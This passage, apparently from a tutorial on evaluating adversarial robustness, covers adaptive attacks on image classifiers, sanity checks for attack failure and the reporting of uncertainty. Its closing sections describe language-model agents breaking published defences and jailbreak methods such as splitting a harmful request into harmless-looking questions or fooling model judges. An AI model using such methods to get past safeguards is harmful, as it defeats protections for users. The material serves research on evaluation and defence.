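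3. **Run strong standard attacks.** AutoAttack and a long PGD run with two different losses take little work, and many defences have fallen to existing attacks without any changes. The tester should also attack the same network with the defence removed. If the attack fails there too, the attack is at fault. An attack that the designers used in training is not enough, because the network may have adapted to it.

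4. **Form a hypothesis about what blocks the search.** Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and source code and listed the components that might make an attack fail. One can test such a hypothesis by disabling a component, for example by fixing the random numbers. If the attack then succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and see where the attack starts to fail.

5. **Write an attack for that hypothesis.** It should be as simple as possible, because the causes of failure are easier to find in a simple attack. Its loss must also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attacker closer to the goal. Suppose an attack must fool both a classifier and a detector, and each gives a score that is positive when fooled. Adding the scores ranks (10, −1) above (1, 1), although only the second pair is a success. Maximising the smaller score ranks them correctly.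 A new attack should also be able to break a defence already known to be weak.

6. **Stop only when stronger settings no longer lower accuracy.** The simplest test is to double the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one pixel unit, but they cite a case that needed a million. The tester should also try more starting points and, for a random defence, average over more draws. A plateau shows only that this attack has reached its limit, so the tester should return to step 4 if any hypothesis remains untested.

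Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they studied, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Software can still do much of the checking.

### Results that a good attack cannot produce

Some results are impossible under a perfect attack, so they reveal a faulty search even when nobody knows the true robust accuracy.

| Change to the test | Result under a good attack | Likely cause if it does not happen |
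|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the change | Accuracy falls to chance or below | The search gets stuck, or the attack contains a bug |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy never rises | Masked gradients, or a step size that does not fit the budget |
| Add more steps | Accuracy never rises | The attack returns its last point instead of its best |
| Replace FGSM with PGD | Accuracy falls or stays the same | A badly chosen step size or a bug in PGD |
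| Compare with gradient-free and transfer attacks | The white-box attack is at least as strong | Masked gradients |
| Compare with random noise | Noise finds no errors that the attack missed | Useless gradients, or a search that is too short |

The first row holds because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. A deterministic network must then give every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes.

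The comparison with other attacks should be made image by image, because an average can hide images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. The comparison can also give false reassurance, because gradient-free attacks often fail on defences that use randomness, and a transfer attack from a very different network may fail on any defence. For the random-noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random changes to each.

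Another check compares the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance $h$,

$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx v^\top \nabla_x L(x)$$

The left-hand side is a finite difference, which needs only the loss values. If the defence is random, both loss values must use the same random draws. If the two sides disagree for many directions, the software is probably computing the wrong gradient, unless the tester has deliberately replaced the gradient using BPDA. The two sides can also disagree occasionally where a ReLU switches on or off.

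A correct gradient can still be useless to an attacker, so the comparison is worth repeating with $h$ close to the attack's step size. The earlier one-pixel classifier with margin $0.45 - r(x)$, where $r$ rounds to the nearest tenth, has a slope of 0 at $x = 0.42$. With $h = 0.001$, the finite difference is also 0, so the gradient passes the check. With $h = 0.05$, the margins at 0.47 and 0.37 are −0.05 and 0.05, and the finite difference is −1, which is the slope an attacker needs.

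The same applies to differentiable components, such as the earlier example $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$. Over very short distances, finite differences agree with its slope, which is often negative, but with $h = 0.01$ they always lie between 0.9 and 1.1. A large discrepancy between the two scales is a sign that the attacker should use a smoother substitute.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues separate these explanations by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

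1. Remove the network's last layer and keep everything before it.
2. Draw random "inner" points well within the budget and at least one "boundary" point at exactly the distance $\varepsilon$.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points, the other for the boundary points. If the new layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new logits to the range of the original ones, because their scale can affect an attack.
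5. Run the original attack with its original settings on the new network.

Each boundary point is now an adversarial example within the budget. The score is the share of images on which the attack finds an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

An attack can score high because the test is too easy, so the researchers also try about as many random points as the attack has steps. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, a high score is weak evidence that the attack works. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding boundary points makes it easier. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if random guessing still does much worse at that setting.

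Defences with detectors need two tests. In the regular test, the planted example must evade the detector. In the inverted test, the detector must reject the planted example, and the attack must find an example that is rejected. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but should not pass both. For one published detector, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. An attack that took account of the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

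Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations that had overestimated robustness, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences in those eleven evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The study included no defence that had held up, so it gives less information about how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Four of the stronger attacks also failed the test, even though they broke their targets.

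The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack moved each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the image's true class. For an image the network already misclassified, this sometimes corrected the error. The planted test could not reveal this flaw, because the new network classifies every original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

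The test can also rank attacks. On the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, the original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, but FAB still found every planted example. Auto-PGD also missed many errors, so the defence's high published figure was probably not due only to the short original attack.

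### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for problems in the attack's own records. Their software raises an alarm for each of six problems and suggests a remedy:

| Problem | Condition for the alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
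| Silent success | The attack found an error but returned a point without one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute model but not the real defence | A better substitute or loss |
| Failure without a limit | The attack finds no error even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

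To measure instability, they compute the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. The measure is

$$V(x) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|\right)$$

One way to test whether an attack has finished is to track the best loss found so far and compute how much of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. A share of 1% or more indicates that the attack has not finished. For example, if the best loss improved by 1.0 during the run and by 0.05 in the last ten steps, the share is 5% and the attack should continue.

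The order of the checks saves computation. The tester first checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on only ten images, because an attack with useless gradients is not worth running on the whole test set. After the full attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these checks finds a problem and the attack still fails, the tester runs the unlimited attack on ten images.

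Attacks often found an adversarial example but failed to return it, an error known as silent success. The PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the network. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, this error discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair evaluations that earlier studies had shown to be wrong. These are some of the robust accuracies on 100 images each:

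| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Auto-PGD was enough to break the ensemble diversity defence, where the original attack had stopped too early. It was not enough for the defences with unstable losses, because it did not average over the noise. Repairing the attacks still required human judgement, since software can report that a substitute or a loss is unsuitable but cannot determine what to use instead.

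The alarms can also be hard to interpret. On six further defences, Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on some of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. Five of these defences are on RobustBench, where nobody has since reduced any defence's robust accuracy to more than one point below its AutoAttack result. For one of the five, trained with the MMA method, the alarm seems justified, because the targeted attack in AutoAttack is much stronger than the two versions of Auto-PGD that Pintor and colleagues used. For the others, the search may fail far from the image and still work well within 8/255.

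### Why passing every check proves nothing

Each check detects a particular kind of failure, and an attack can fail in a way that none of them detects. Suppose the loss around an image has a broad, smooth maximum where the classification is still correct, and PGD reaches it from every starting point. An error exists elsewhere within the budget, but only where 20 particular pixel values each fall within a certain tenth of their allowed range. A random change lands there with a probability of $10^{-20}$, so a million random attempts would almost certainly miss it.

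In this case, the gradients are correct, extra steps do not help, and gradient-free attacks do no better than PGD. An attack with no limit on perturbation size can succeed by moving far from the original input. The planted test can succeed too, because its new last layer creates a different error that may be easier to find.

A failed check doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. An error in the proof removes the reason to believe the theorem, but the theorem may still be true.

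Confidence in a defence has to come partly from other people trying and failing to break it. Such testing is much easier if the designers publish their code and the trained network. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences for its 2018 study as testing them.

### Counting robust images and reporting uncertainty

As in AutoAttack, an image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Let $c(a, x_i)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the figure to report is

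$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\, c(a,x_i)$$

If one attack breaks the first half of the images and another breaks the second half, each leaves 50% accuracy. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, so robust accuracy is 0%. Leaving the image unchanged should count as one of the attacks, so that an image the network already misclassifies never counts as robust.

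The result also depends on which test images the researchers use. For a measured accuracy $p$, an approximate 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$:

| Number of images | Accuracy of 11% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.1 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.0 points |

This margin covers only the error from the choice of images. If the attack is weak, the true robust accuracy can be far below the whole range. Researchers should also state what their "±" measures. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives 11.3% ± 2.5% in its corrected re-test of the defense. The 2.5 is the spread over ten runs on 100 images and does not include the error from using so few images.

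Two defences are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 60 are classified correctly under attack only by defence A and 40 only by defence B. A's accuracy under attack is then two percentage points higher than B's, with a standard error of about one point. If each defence were tested on its own random set of 1,000 images and had an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

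Randomised defences need extra care in testing, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Suppose a defence misclassifies every unmodified image 11% of the time, independently on each try. After 20 tries, about 90% of the images would have been misclassified at least once without any attack. Testers should therefore finalise the adversarial examples, then classify each one many times with new random draws and report the average. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the defence had misclassified at first, since it might classify them correctly on another try.

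The attack should save its final images, and a separate program should load its own copy of the original dataset, check that every pixel is within the budget and the valid range, and run the unmodified defence on the saved images. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their first attack exceeded its budget. If the images are saved in ordinary 8-bit format, the program should classify the saved versions, because rounding can undo an attack that barely succeeded.

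### What a certificate adds

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share of certified images is a lower bound. If the best attack leaves 55% of the test images correctly classified and a certificate covers 40%, the true robust accuracy on those images lies between 40% and 55%. A better attack or a better proof could narrow the gap.

For most large networks, the available proofs of robustness, called certificates, are too weak to replace attacks, so testers should report a certificate alongside the attack results when one is available. Both results must use the same norm, perturbation budget and images. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a certificate covers only the images for which someone has computed it, so any statement about new images is a statistical estimate. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, classify many noisy copies of an image and give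 a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

### Can an AI agent carry out the test?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. It contains 75 defences. To find realistic ones, the researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of this code still didn't run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 defences come from a Google self-study course, whose designers rewrote known defences in clear, simple code.

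The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may also receive the paper, though this did not help in early trials. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half of its value on unmodified images. This criterion makes scoring objective, but an attack can succeed even if the defence remains considerably robust.

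The researchers' agent worked in four stages: it ran the defence, made it differentiable, applied FGSM and then extended this to PGD. These are the numbers of the 51 real defences on which each model completed each stage:

| Model | Defence runs | Differentiable | FGSM works | PGD works | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
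| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |

Average accuracy without any attack is 85.8%. The paper gives inconsistent success counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reporting nine in another place. On the 24 teaching exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18 successes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 13, the reverse of their order on real research code, so skill on tidy exercises was a poor guide to skill on real code.

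Many failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures were more familiar. One model replaced a non-differentiable component with an invented gradient that was useless for the attack, and when a defence obfuscated its gradients so that PGD made no progress, the agent never found the right remedy.

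These scores date from March 2025 and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what current agents can do. They are consistent with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adapting an attack is the hard part, but they don't show that it can never be automated. An agent that breaks a defence provides evidence that anyone can check, but a defence may still be weak even if the agent fails to break it.

### Why language models are harder to test

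Testing image classifiers is difficult even though the budget, the goal and the measure of success are all precisely defined. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacking and defending language models has lost this precision. One of their main examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

The threat model is harder to state for jailbreaks than for image attacks because a jailbreak can be any text. Limiting the change to an image helps preserve its true class, but jailbreaks don't need a similar limit because harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

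There is also no equally reliable standard attack for language models. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that PGD relies on, and existing gradient-based searches are inefficient. A common substitute goal is to make the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, but such an answer may still be harmless. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods. This makes it difficult to test a defence systematically against its worst case.

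Measuring success requires judging whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it may block the answers that the judge would label harmful and miss other harmful ones, so it would score almost perfectly without being safe. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

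Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than making a classifier robust, because a model only has to avoid certain content, not identify the right class. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

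One recommendation is that research aimed at scientific understanding study narrower problems with precise rules, as work on image classifiers did with perturbation budgets. This would make results comparable, though a defence that succeeds under narrow rules might still fail against an attacker who ignores them. Work on real security can be useful without such rules, since one confirmed harmful answer refutes a claim that a model never gives any.
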